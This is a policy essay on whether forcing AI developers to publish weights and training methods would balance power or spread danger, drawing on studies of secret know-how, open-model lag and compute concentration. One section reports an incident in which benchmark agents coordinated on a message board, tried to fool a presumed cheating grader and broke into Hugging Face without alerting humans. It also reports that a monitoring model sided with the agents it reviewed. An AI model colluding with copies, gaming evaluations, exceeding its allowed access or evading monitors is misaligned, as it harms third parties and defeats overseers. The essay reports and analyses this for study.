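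The essay suggests that programs able to read each other's code could verify each other's promises, and so cooperate where strangers wouldn't risk it. That would be useful as long as the programs served their owners, but otherwise it would help AIs make agreements with each other at our expense, which is what Leahy feared. Forced release would produce many systems and might make it easier for them to read each other, but someone would still have to build the rest of the checks.

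### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI unintentionally ran a large test of what AI agents do when they find one another. An agent is an AI system that does a task on its own, for example by running commands on a computer. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret code, or "flag". The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in complete isolation.

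Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behavior of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents given impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

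Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. Submitting these flags would have earned them full marks, but they had read the paper describing the benchmark and wrongly inferred that OpenAI was using an automated grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of agents tried to fool this grader, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about it. About 700 joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 active on the board at its height.

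The agents did very little to restrain one another. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but the investigators found only one that refused outright to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. One summed up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some ruined their own chances of passing in order to gather information for the group. The agents developed rules for vetoing and pausing each other's work, but mostly used them to avoid disrupting one another, which probably helped the attack.

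This counts against the idea that large numbers are enough to keep AI systems in check, but it is much weaker evidence about the independent systems Hotz had in mind. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. All were trying to pass the same benchmark. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with others in certain cases. No agent on the board had as strong a reason to stop another as a bank's AI would have to stop a thief's.

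collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports a second case, with about 18,000 posts on an obscure German-language wiki where agents shared answers to a web research task. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. If that is accurate, this case has the same limitation, because they also came from one developer.

Forced release could make the wider world more like that message board. If the best model were free, many people would run copies of it, and fewer might pay to train something different. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie a large share of applications, their flaws can cause many failures at once. A model's tendency to side with its own copies could be one of those flaws. Owners would give their copies different goals and retrain some of them, which would restore some independence, though it is hard to say how much. Hotz's argument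 depends on systems that differ enough to oppose one another, and a duty to publish might produce more copies of fewer distinct models.

The investigation also depended on one AI checking others. The researchers had too much material to read in the time available, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies, but *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that they weren't confident they would have caught one. Hotz hoped an AI in his room would protect him from other people's AIs. If that AI were a copy of the attacker, it might be persuaded by the attacker's reasoning.

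The incident also gives opponents of forced release little support, since it happened at a company that kept its weights private. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May. OpenAI took the shared store offline and rebuilt it in early July, but agents soon used the new one to communicate. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised better isolation and closer monitoring. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used the same phrase in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and added that it might be the last such warning.

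Keeping the weights private made the failure easier to contain and study. The agents were running in OpenAI's systems, so the company could change its safeguards for all of them and give investigators the transcripts. By the time Hugging Face shut out the last attackers on 13 July, most of the agents had stopped, probably because some outside process had ended their runs. If the same agents had been running on thousands of private machines, no single company could have switched them all off or collected all the records.

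OpenAI described the main model in the attack as a research model that it did not intend to turn into a product. A duty to publish at product launch would not have applied to this model, but a duty to publish when training ended might have required OpenAI to release it before anyone knew what it would do.

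## How much training know-how is secret, and how fast it spreads

Leahy thought some developers had very large secret advantages in software, while Hotz could believe in a tenfold advantage but not a millionfold one. Neither offered measurements. Researchers have since tried to measure how much developers differ and how quickly the rest catch up, but their estimates have very wide margins of error.

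### What developers could write down

A developer that had to publish its training methods could hand over a great deal. The network design, training code, settings, datasets and mixing proportions all fit in files, which a competent team with enough chips could follow.

Other know-how is learned more through practice. A training run on thousands of chips may go well for a month before the model's error suddenly jumps. The cause might be a faulty chip, a bad batch of text, or a setting that is too aggressive for a network of that size. The engineers have to decide whether to carry on or go back to a saved copy and change something, while the chips continue to cost money. A log will record their decision, but someone who has dealt with many such failures will probably recognise the next one faster than someone who has only read about them. Judging data also takes experience, because a published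 recipe gives the mixture that worked for one model, and the next model may need a different one.

Small experiments only partly replace this experience. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, quotes him to explain why developers need so much compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes methods with the opposite pattern, which show their full value only when a developer uses a lot of compute. A small team could try such a method, see no benefit and drop it.

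A list of failed experiments may therefore be one of a leading developer's most valuable documents. A law requiring publication of "the methods used to train the model" might not cover it, because the developer didn't use the methods that failed.

There is little direct evidence about how much this unwritten skill is worth, but newcomers with enough money seem able to hire people who have it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another at a time when the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the group spanned less than five months of progress. It included a model from xAI, which Elon Musk had founded only in 2023, so any tricks its rivals had that nobody else could learn weren't keeping them far ahead.

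### Looking for a "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the most direct attempt to measure developers' private advantages. The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they found or estimated the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then fitted this equation:

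ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β* log<sub>10</sub>(*c*) + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

Here *y* is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and *c* is its training compute. The term *δ* depends on when the model came out, so it captures improvements that the whole field shared. The term *ν* depends on who made the model and is the "secret sauce". The term *ε* is the remainder, which is specific to the individual model.

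Expressed as a multiple of compute, a developer's advantage is 10^(*ν*/*β*). Microsoft's *ν* is 1.41 and *β* is 0.79, so Microsoft got as much out of its compute as a typical small developer would get out of about 60 times more. Nvidia had about the same advantage, while DeepSeek's was only 2.3 times. Shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to using 7.5 times more compute.

These figures seem to favour Leahy, but Mertens and colleagues generally attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of the period, scored 30%. GPT-4.5, the best at the end, scored 85% and used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. They calculate that this extra compute explains more than the entire improvement, because GPT-4.5 was rather inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. The difference between OpenAI's secret sauce and Meta's contributed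 very little.

Private techniques mattered much more for making small models good. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell fiftyfold in about two years, and companies' private techniques contributed about as much to this as shared progress did. This suggests that requiring developers to publish their training methods would help people make fairly capable models with little compute more than it would help them match the leader.

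The data are weakest for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developers Leahy most likely had in mind. These companies don't publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on one website's estimates, and they had few models from each company. Converting OpenAI's *ν* in the same way gives an advantage of about ten times over small developers, which matches Hotz's number. But the standard error is so large that the usual 95% range runs from a fifth to more than 500 times, which is too wide to settle the argument between Leahy and Hotz.

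The data also exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have driven much of the progress since late 2024. And because *ν* is a single number for each company over the whole period, it can't show whether an advantage lasted two years or leaked after two months, which is what a legislator would most want to know.

"Secret sauce" is also a slightly misleading name for what the equation measures. A company's advantage may come from better data, better engineers or a larger model that it used as a teacher, and only some of these are secrets. Most of the 809 models had open weights, including the Microsoft and Nvidia models that showed large advantages. Anyone could download these models, yet other developers evidently couldn't train their own as efficiently.

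Even a company's own staff can't repeat its successes at will. After controlling for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times more efficiently than those near the bottom. Some of this gap reflects specialisation, since a model tuned for exams will do better on them, but some probably reflects luck and judgement, which a rival wouldn't get from reading the company's documents.

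### Tenfold or a millionfold

The tenfold advantage that Hotz could believe in is easier to judge against the normal speed of software progress, which researchers usually measure as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If a developer needs a third as much compute this year as last to reach the same level, its software has improved threefold.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper also led by Anson Ho. It covers only the main stage of training, from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually round this to a threefold reduction per year.

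In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that a year of software progress improves a model as much as a roughly sixfold increase in compute. They assumed that a model's capability equals *k* times the logarithm of its compute, plus a term *b* for the quality of its software. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and they estimated *k* at 0.168, so the yearly gain is *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6. This estimate depends heavily on *k*, which they could measure only on three families of Meta's models, with four models in each. One family gave a gain of 4 times a year and another gave 20. Allowing for the error within each family, the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

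*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. It looks at the model trained with the least computing power to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. One way of averaging the results gives a 60-fold efficiency gain a year, and another gives 16-fold. Taking other studies into account, the author expects about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

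MIRI's figure measures how quickly it gets cheaper to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up in this way is easier than pushing the frontier forward, because followers know the goal is attainable and can often learn from the model that got there first. It is also more relevant to forced release, which concerns followers. But developers increasingly tune their models for popular tests, so some of the apparent catching up may not carry over to real work.

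Epoch AI's essay surveys these estimates and guesses that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, but says this guess could easily change. At that rate, software would improve a millionfold in six years. The essay doubts even this rate, because DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2 and isn't very different in design.

Better data may explain much of the gain. Another possible explanation is that a few methods become more valuable as developers use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed the main innovations one at a time from small models. Even after adding estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. When they trained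 models of different sizes, the advantage of a modern design over an old one grew from about 6 times to 26 times as compute rose thirtyfold. Extending that trend to the scale of large models gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, but the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude.

Hotz therefore looks right about single discoveries. The transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use, was perhaps the most important discovery of the past decade. Epoch AI estimates that it brought a 10- to 50-fold improvement at large scale, and Google's researchers published it in 2017. To get a million times ahead, a company would have to make many such discoveries and keep them all secret for years.

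Leahy's argument doesn't require a factor of a million, though. A developer with a few private methods, each giving a twofold or threefold gain, would soon have a tenfold lead. Whether anyone has such a lead depends on how long the methods stay private.

### How far open models trail

Outsiders can't count the leading companies' secrets, but they can compare those companies' models with the ones others have published. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, a scale built with the method of Ho and colleagues. That is about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. *Beyond the Binary*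 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

Governments have looked especially at hacking. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber abilities. It put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The strongest open model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese developer Z.ai. On short, narrow tasks GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated network attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, also matched older closed systems.

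The newest figure is a little longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on cyber abilities. The difference does not establish a trend, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

Published tests probably overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't have trained on, as on public ones. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to the newsletter Interconnects, both CAISI and Epoch AI run models in simple, standard set-ups without the coding tools that developers train them to use. This makes the comparison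 fair, but it may miss some of what each model can do in practice.

If software improves by a factor of *g* each year and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader's software advantage is roughly *g*<sup>*L*/12</sup>.

| Yearly software improvement | Lead if 4 months ahead | Lead if 7 months ahead | Lead if 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3 times |
| 6 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 6 times |
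| 10 times | 2.2 times | 3.8 times | 10 times |
| 60 times | 3.9 times | 10.9 times | 60 times |

The lag and rate of progress that seem most likely give a lead of about two to four times. A tenfold lead would require a much longer lag or a rate of progress close to MIRI's highest estimate.

Even these leads may be too large, because the table's estimates attribute the whole lag to software, and the makers of open models also have less hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much compute as OpenAI, although Epoch AI labels the OpenAI figure speculative. If these estimates are right, Moonshot's software was considerably better than OpenAI's had been the previous summer. That would be remarkable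 for a company without access to OpenAI's secrets, unless it had learned from OpenAI's models or similar ones.

### What the lag leaves out

A trailing developer can shorten its lag by discovering a method independently, hiring someone who knows it, stealing it, or copying the finished model's abilities through distillation. These four routes have very different implications for a duty to publish.

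Distillation can greatly reduce the compute a follower needs. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT for about 3% of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which someone else had already trained. Copying a model also doesn't by itself give the follower a way to surpass it.

Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that if the accusations of distillation are true, Chinese open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". He notes that others doubt the accusations, because the timing doesn't fit or because distillation may not work well enough. The dispute matters here because distillation transfers abilities but not methods. A follower could be four months behind and still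 have little idea how the leader trained its model, so it would learn something new if the leader published its methods.

When rivals can quickly rediscover a method on their own, however, a duty to publish it saves them little more than a few months of work. OpenAI kept secret the method behind o1, its first reasoning model, and within months DeepSeek had a comparable model with open weights. Epoch AI thinks fast software progress makes this less surprising, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. OpenAI's launch of o1 had also shown competitors that the approach worked, which narrowed their search.

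People who change jobs take their unwritten skill with them as well as secrets, so hiring can transfer know-how that a duty to publish would miss. Theft can give a rival the weights or the training code, but thieves seldom share what they take. A government that stole a frontier model might have it on the day its maker finished it, even while the published lag was four months. Forced release would then change nothing for that government, but it would still matter a good deal to everyone without a copy.

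The measured lag also leaves out models that nobody outside the company can use. Epoch AI and AISI count from the date a closed model becomes available for testing, and its maker may have been using it for months by then. If a company uses a model internally for six months before launch and open developers match it four months after launch, the real lag is ten months. The OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which the company never meant to sell, would not appear in their figures.

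An average lag can also hide a sudden jump. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February. But in April, two other closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever recorded. When AISI published its estimate, nobody knew how long open developers would take to match those two. The lag can be measured only for levels of ability that open developers have already reached, so it is least informative about new and unusual abilities, which are the ones a legislator would worry about.

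### What a duty to publish would change

If open developers reliably catch up within four to seven months, a duty to publish weights would mainly bring each new ability to the public that much sooner. If the law gave developers six months after launch to comply, they would often be publishing models that open ones already matched. The law would have a much larger effect if it applied on the day training ended.

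If the important training methods stay secret for years, forced release would change much more. Developers with plenty of chips could quickly adopt methods they might never have found, and no company could build a private lead worth ten times or more. Any dangerous ability that depended on those methods would spread just as quickly.

The evidence favours the shorter estimate for abilities, at least those that ordinary tests measure, but it is much weaker evidence about methods. The makers of open models could be keeping up by distilling, in which case the leading companies may still have many techniques that nobody has copied. Leahy could therefore be right about the tricks even though open models are no longer far behind.

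These months could become far more valuable if AI systems take over AI research, as Leahy argued in reply to Hotz's tenfold limit. He imagined a tenfold discovery that produces a system as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one small computer. Its owner buys a thousand such computers, and the thousand copies improve the software another two, five or ten times. Leahy put the total gain from hardware and software at ten thousand or a hundred thousand times, without any single discovery that Hotz would have called impossible.

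A shortage of compute might still slow software progress. If the most valuable methods help only in very large training runs, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a company can't improve its software quickly without more chips, however many automated researchers it has. Epoch AI's essay cites this as a reason for growing doubt that automated research would lead to an explosion of progress, but it still gives about a 15% chance that such research would improve software a hundred-thousandfold within a year.

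At today's guess of tenfold a year, a four-month lead amounts to a factor of about 2.2. At 100,000-fold a year, it would be about 46. The lag would probably grow too, since a company with an automated researcher would have good reason to keep it private, and rivals can't distil a model they have no access to. A duty to publish would then do the most to prevent one company from getting far ahead of the others. It would also give the automated researcher to everyone with the hardware to run it, when people had the least time to react.

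A government that waits for progress to speed up before imposing such a duty could easily act too late. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon they could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress from benchmark scores. Under realistic conditions, their method took two to three months, and when nothing had changed it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A regulator who relied on it would use up more than half of a four-month lag before noticing anything, and would notice nothing if the company didn't release its new models.

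## Whether the same software would make actors equal

If every developer obeyed a duty to publish its training methods, and all of them adopted the best methods at once, they would have the same software, as Leahy said Hotz's cap required. They would still have different amounts of hardware. Effective compute is hardware multiplied by software efficiency, so their effective compute would be as unequal as their hardware.

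### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, developer A has 1,000 units of hardware and private methods that make it ten times as efficient as anyone else. Developer B has 100 units and ordinary software. A hundred small actors have 20 units each and also use ordinary software. The harm threshold is 150 units of effective compute. A law then requires A to publish its methods, and everyone else becomes as efficient as A.

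| Actor | Hardware | Effective compute before release | Effective compute after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Developer B | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Each of the hundred small actors | 20 | 20 | 200 |

Before the release, A leads B by 100 to 1 and has 83% of all the effective compute. Afterwards A leads by 10 to 1 and has 32%, the same as its share of the hardware. This reduces the concentration of power that worries Hotz, but it also raises the number of actors above the harm threshold from one to all 102. Forced release can therefore equalise power and increase danger at the same time, because the methods that help B catch up also lift the small actors over the threshold.

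In this example, publication adds danger from small actors only if the threshold is between 20 and 200 units. If it were lower, every actor could already cause a catastrophe. If it were higher, the small actors couldn't reach it even with A's methods. Nobody knows where the real threshold is, or whether a single number could describe it.

### Leahy's hundred actors

Leahy in effect claimed that the real world resembles this example when he said that more than a hundred actors could already "break the world" with the right software. He gave no source for the figure and named none of the actors. When Hotz asked how exactly the world would get killed, Leahy agreed he had made too big a leap and went back to describing a single runaway system.

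To test his claim, someone would need to know how many actors can use a given amount of hardware, and what that hardware could do with the best possible software. Epoch AI has made some progress on the hardware. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024.

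That leaves about 5.8 million for everyone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that a laboratory with a million could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once. If "dozens" means at least 24, each run needs no more than about 42,000, and the remaining owners have enough for roughly 140 runs. So a hundred actors outside the five giants may well have enough hardware between them for each to train a model the size of GPT-4, but nobody has shown that it is divided evenly enough for that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of the world's chips in an "Other" category without breaking it down by owner. It also counts only those who own chips, not those who rent them, so it can neither confirm nor refute Leahy's figure.

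Finding out what the hardware could do is harder. A tester could train models at GPT-4's scale with the best methods now available, remove their safeguards and measure what they could help someone do. Experience since the debate provides a cruder test. At threefold a year, software has become about 27 times more efficient, many organisations have the improvements, and none has caused a catastrophe. This counts against the idea that a hundred actors were one ordinary improvement away from catastrophe in 2023. It is weaker evidence about the safety of methods that nobody has discovered yet, and few of the organisations with that much hardware want to cause a catastrophe.

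Hotz didn't really dispute the number. He replied that relative power is what matters, and that as long as power stays in balance, "I'm not concerned with the amount of power in the world." By that standard, a small actor in the example is better off after the release, because A used to be 500 times stronger and is now only 50 times stronger. This is a good reply if other people's strength can stop someone from causing harm, but the better ratio doesn't help if an actor with 200 units can do something terrible however strong its neighbours are.

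### Who stays ahead when everyone shares

The example also covers only the moment of release, but software and hardware keep improving afterward. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyzes how this affects large and small developers. It treats a model's performance as depending on how many operations a developer can buy and how much performance its algorithms get out of each operation. When either improves, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it, which the paper calls the access effect. For example, one standard image-recognition model cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

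The same improvement also lets a developer get more performance for the money it already spends, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spender benefits too, so it reaches each new capability first, while smaller developers are reaching the previous one. Their basic model assumes that efficiency improvements benefit everyone equally. Forced release of methods is meant to create this situation, yet the largest developer still leads in the model.

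Pilz and colleagues later drop this assumption because leading developers had stopped sharing what they learned. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected such secrecy to widen the gap. Publishing the methods would remove the advantage the leader gets from secrecy, but not the advantage it gets from spending more.

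Small developers catch up when performance on a task has an upper limit. Programs could already recognise more than 99% of handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves performance on that task very little. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a tiny lead can be worth a great deal where people compete directly, as in financial trading, where the trader with the slightly faster algorithm gets the profit.

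Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turned this distinction into a theorem. They compare a developer whose budget stays fixed with one whose budget grows exponentially, and assume that both benefit from the same progress in hardware and algorithms. The first developer's effective compute grows by a factor of *f* each year and the second's by a larger factor, *g*. Let *P*(*C*) be performance with effective compute *C*. The small developer eventually catches up if

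*P*(*g*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>) − *P*(*f*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>) → 0

as the number of years *t* increases. This always happens if *P* has an upper limit. If *P* has no limit, then under mild conditions it happens only when *P* grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

The small developer can therefore catch up by one measure of an ability and still lag by another. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a bigger computer is useless to anyone who only wants to beat humans, though it still helps against other chess programs.

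Leahy's and Hotz's measures differ in this way too. Leahy's harm threshold is like beating the world champion, since an actor either can cause the catastrophe or can't, and ability beyond that point adds little. Hotz's balance of power is like a contest between chess programs. If so, even without forced release, Leahy's danger will tend to get closer over time, while the lead that Hotz fears will tend to remain. In the worked example, if publicly available software improved threefold a year, the hundred small actors would go from 20 units to 150 in about 22 months. Forced release would then bring forward a danger that was coming anyway, and the value of waiting those 22 months would depend on what people could do in that time.

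Fogelson and colleagues also say catching up may take a long time, and that the leader may pull further ahead first. They think some dangers have no threshold. For instance, the number of targets an attacker can hit keeps rising with more compute.

### Methods that need a large computer

So far, A's methods have been worth the same tenfold gain to everyone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual formula, in which software efficiency simply multiplies compute, misspecified. It offers an extreme alternative:

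capability = min(*q*, *T*) × *T*

Here *q* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help a developer only until *q* reaches *T*, after which it needs more hardware to benefit from them. A small developer could therefore know all of the industry's secret algorithms and be unable to use most of them.

The evidence comes mainly from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the transformer's advantage over an older network design grew with compute. A revised version of their paper reconstructs a total gain from better algorithms of about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023 models, well short of the 22,000-fold estimate they set out to explain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the reconstructed gain comes from the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, and the benefit of both changes depends on the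 amount of compute. For a very small training run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, they think a decade of better algorithms may have yielded a gain of about 20-fold, less than the decade's improvement in hardware. They conclude that large developers have gained more from algorithms than small ones.

In the revised paper, the transformer's advantage rises from about 8 times to 29 times over a roughly thirtyfold range of compute, or roughly as compute to the power 0.4. If A's methods in the worked example scale the same way and multiply A's effective compute by ten, they would multiply B's by about four and a small actor's by only two. After the release, B would have about 400 units of effective compute and each small actor about 40. A would lead B by 25 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and only two actors would be above the harm threshold instead of 102. Scale-dependence would therefore weaken both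 Hotz's case for forced release and Leahy's case against it.

Relying on this would be rash. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (another word for weights), which is tiny by current standards, and the estimate for 2023 extends the trend far beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues also tested several smaller improvements that seemed to help equally at every scale. They didn't experiment with data selection, and their study covers only the period before reasoning models. Researchers published both of the scale-dependent changes, and a leading company's private methods today might follow a different pattern.

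Mertens and colleagues give some reason to think they do. They found that the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 between 2022 and 2025, counting shared progress, company methods and improvements specific to one model, which is a large gain for people with little hardware. The two findings may be compatible, because Gundlach and colleagues mostly studied network design, while a small developer can also use better data or learn from a larger model. But they suggest opposite things about what small actors would gain from a company's published methods. Ho and colleagues assumed that improvements are worth the same at every scale and left testing this to future work, so their sixfold estimate of yearly software progress doesn't help decide between the two findings.

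Researchers may also be finding methods suited to large computers because those are the computers they have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers with a long-term shortage of compute might learn to make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the methods depend on scale partly because of where money has been spent, and a strict limit on hardware could weaken that dependence.

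### Running a finished model

All of this concerns training. A law that made A publish its weights would spare everyone else the cost of training the model, however little hardware they had. They would still need enough hardware to run it, and the best open models are now very large.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, which describes it as the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class. NVIDIA says that only 104 billion of these are active for each token, the fragment of text a model reads or writes in one step. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the next token may need different parameters, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory to run at a reasonable speed.

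Yotta Labs (2026) says the weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Eight powerful chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each have about 1.54 terabytes in total, so the weights don't quite fit, and the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Yotta Labs therefore recommends connecting several machines. According to Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a working service but hasn't published a minimum. Yotta Labs and Northflank both sell computing services, so they have some reason to make running the model sound difficult. Hugging Face lists a Dell server with newer Nvidia chips as compatible, which suggests that a smaller set-up may be enough. Even a server like that is very different from the AI that Hotz wanted to have in his own room to protect him.

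People who can't afford the machines can pay someone else to run the model. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* lists a price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the same as Moonshot charges. A million tokens is several long books, so almost anyone can afford it. Customers of such a service depend on a provider again, but they can avoid its filters without owning any hardware if they rent chips directly and load the weights themselves.

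Publishing the weights therefore gives every actor a model of almost the same quality, but they still differ in how much they can use it. Suppose one running copy of A's model needs 10 units of hardware. A can run 100 copies, B can run ten, and each small actor can run two. If a harm needs only one copy to advise someone patiently, two copies may be as bad as a hundred. If it needs thousands of agents working at the same time, the actor with the most hardware is still the most dangerous. If a copy needs 50 units, the small actors can't run it on their own machines and have to rent or combine hardware.

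If a law forced A to publish only its methods, the small actors would also have to pay for training, so publishing the weights would bring them above the harm threshold more directly.

### What a cap would add

The leading laboratories use surprisingly similar amounts of hardware. Epoch AI estimated how much each of five laboratories was using in December 2025. The last column below divides these estimates by the 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were probably in operation, so its figures are even rougher.

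| Laboratory | Best estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Approximate share of the world's working total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

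OpenAI had less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, so if all five used the same methods, none would be very far ahead of the others. Forced release of methods would come closest to creating equality among companies that are already enormous.

None of the five laboratories was using as much as 20% of the world's compute, the lower of Hotz's two limits. But Google as a whole owned about a quarter, which is between that limit and the higher one, 51%. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs some of Google's own models. A 20% cap on ownership would therefore have affected Google immediately, while the same cap on use would not have affected any of the five laboratories.

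The laboratories could reach the limit within a few years, and a law that makes them publish their methods would not prevent this. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple projection in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their supply every year while the world's supply triples. Within two and a half years they have 40%, which would put each at Hotz's 20% limit if they split it equally, and within five years they have about 80%. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, and its own figures suggest the pace would be very hard to sustain.

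In the worked example, A starts with 83% of all effective compute. If the law capped every owner at 20% of the hardware and made A sell the excess to the other actors, but let A keep its methods secret, A would still have 71%. If the law made A publish its methods but set no cap, A would have 32%. With both measures, A would have 20%. Forced release reduces A's share more than the cap does in this case, but Hotz needs both, and he would need the cap more as the largest companies grew.

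Hotz's 20% cap depends on methods being equally useful at every scale. Suppose one organisation has 20% of the world's hardware and eighty others have 1% each, and the value of shared methods grows with compute, as the transformer's advantage did. The large organisation would then have about 45% of the world's effective compute, even though everyone uses the same software. To get the balance he wanted, Hotz would have to set his cap well below 20%, at least when the other organisations are many and much smaller.

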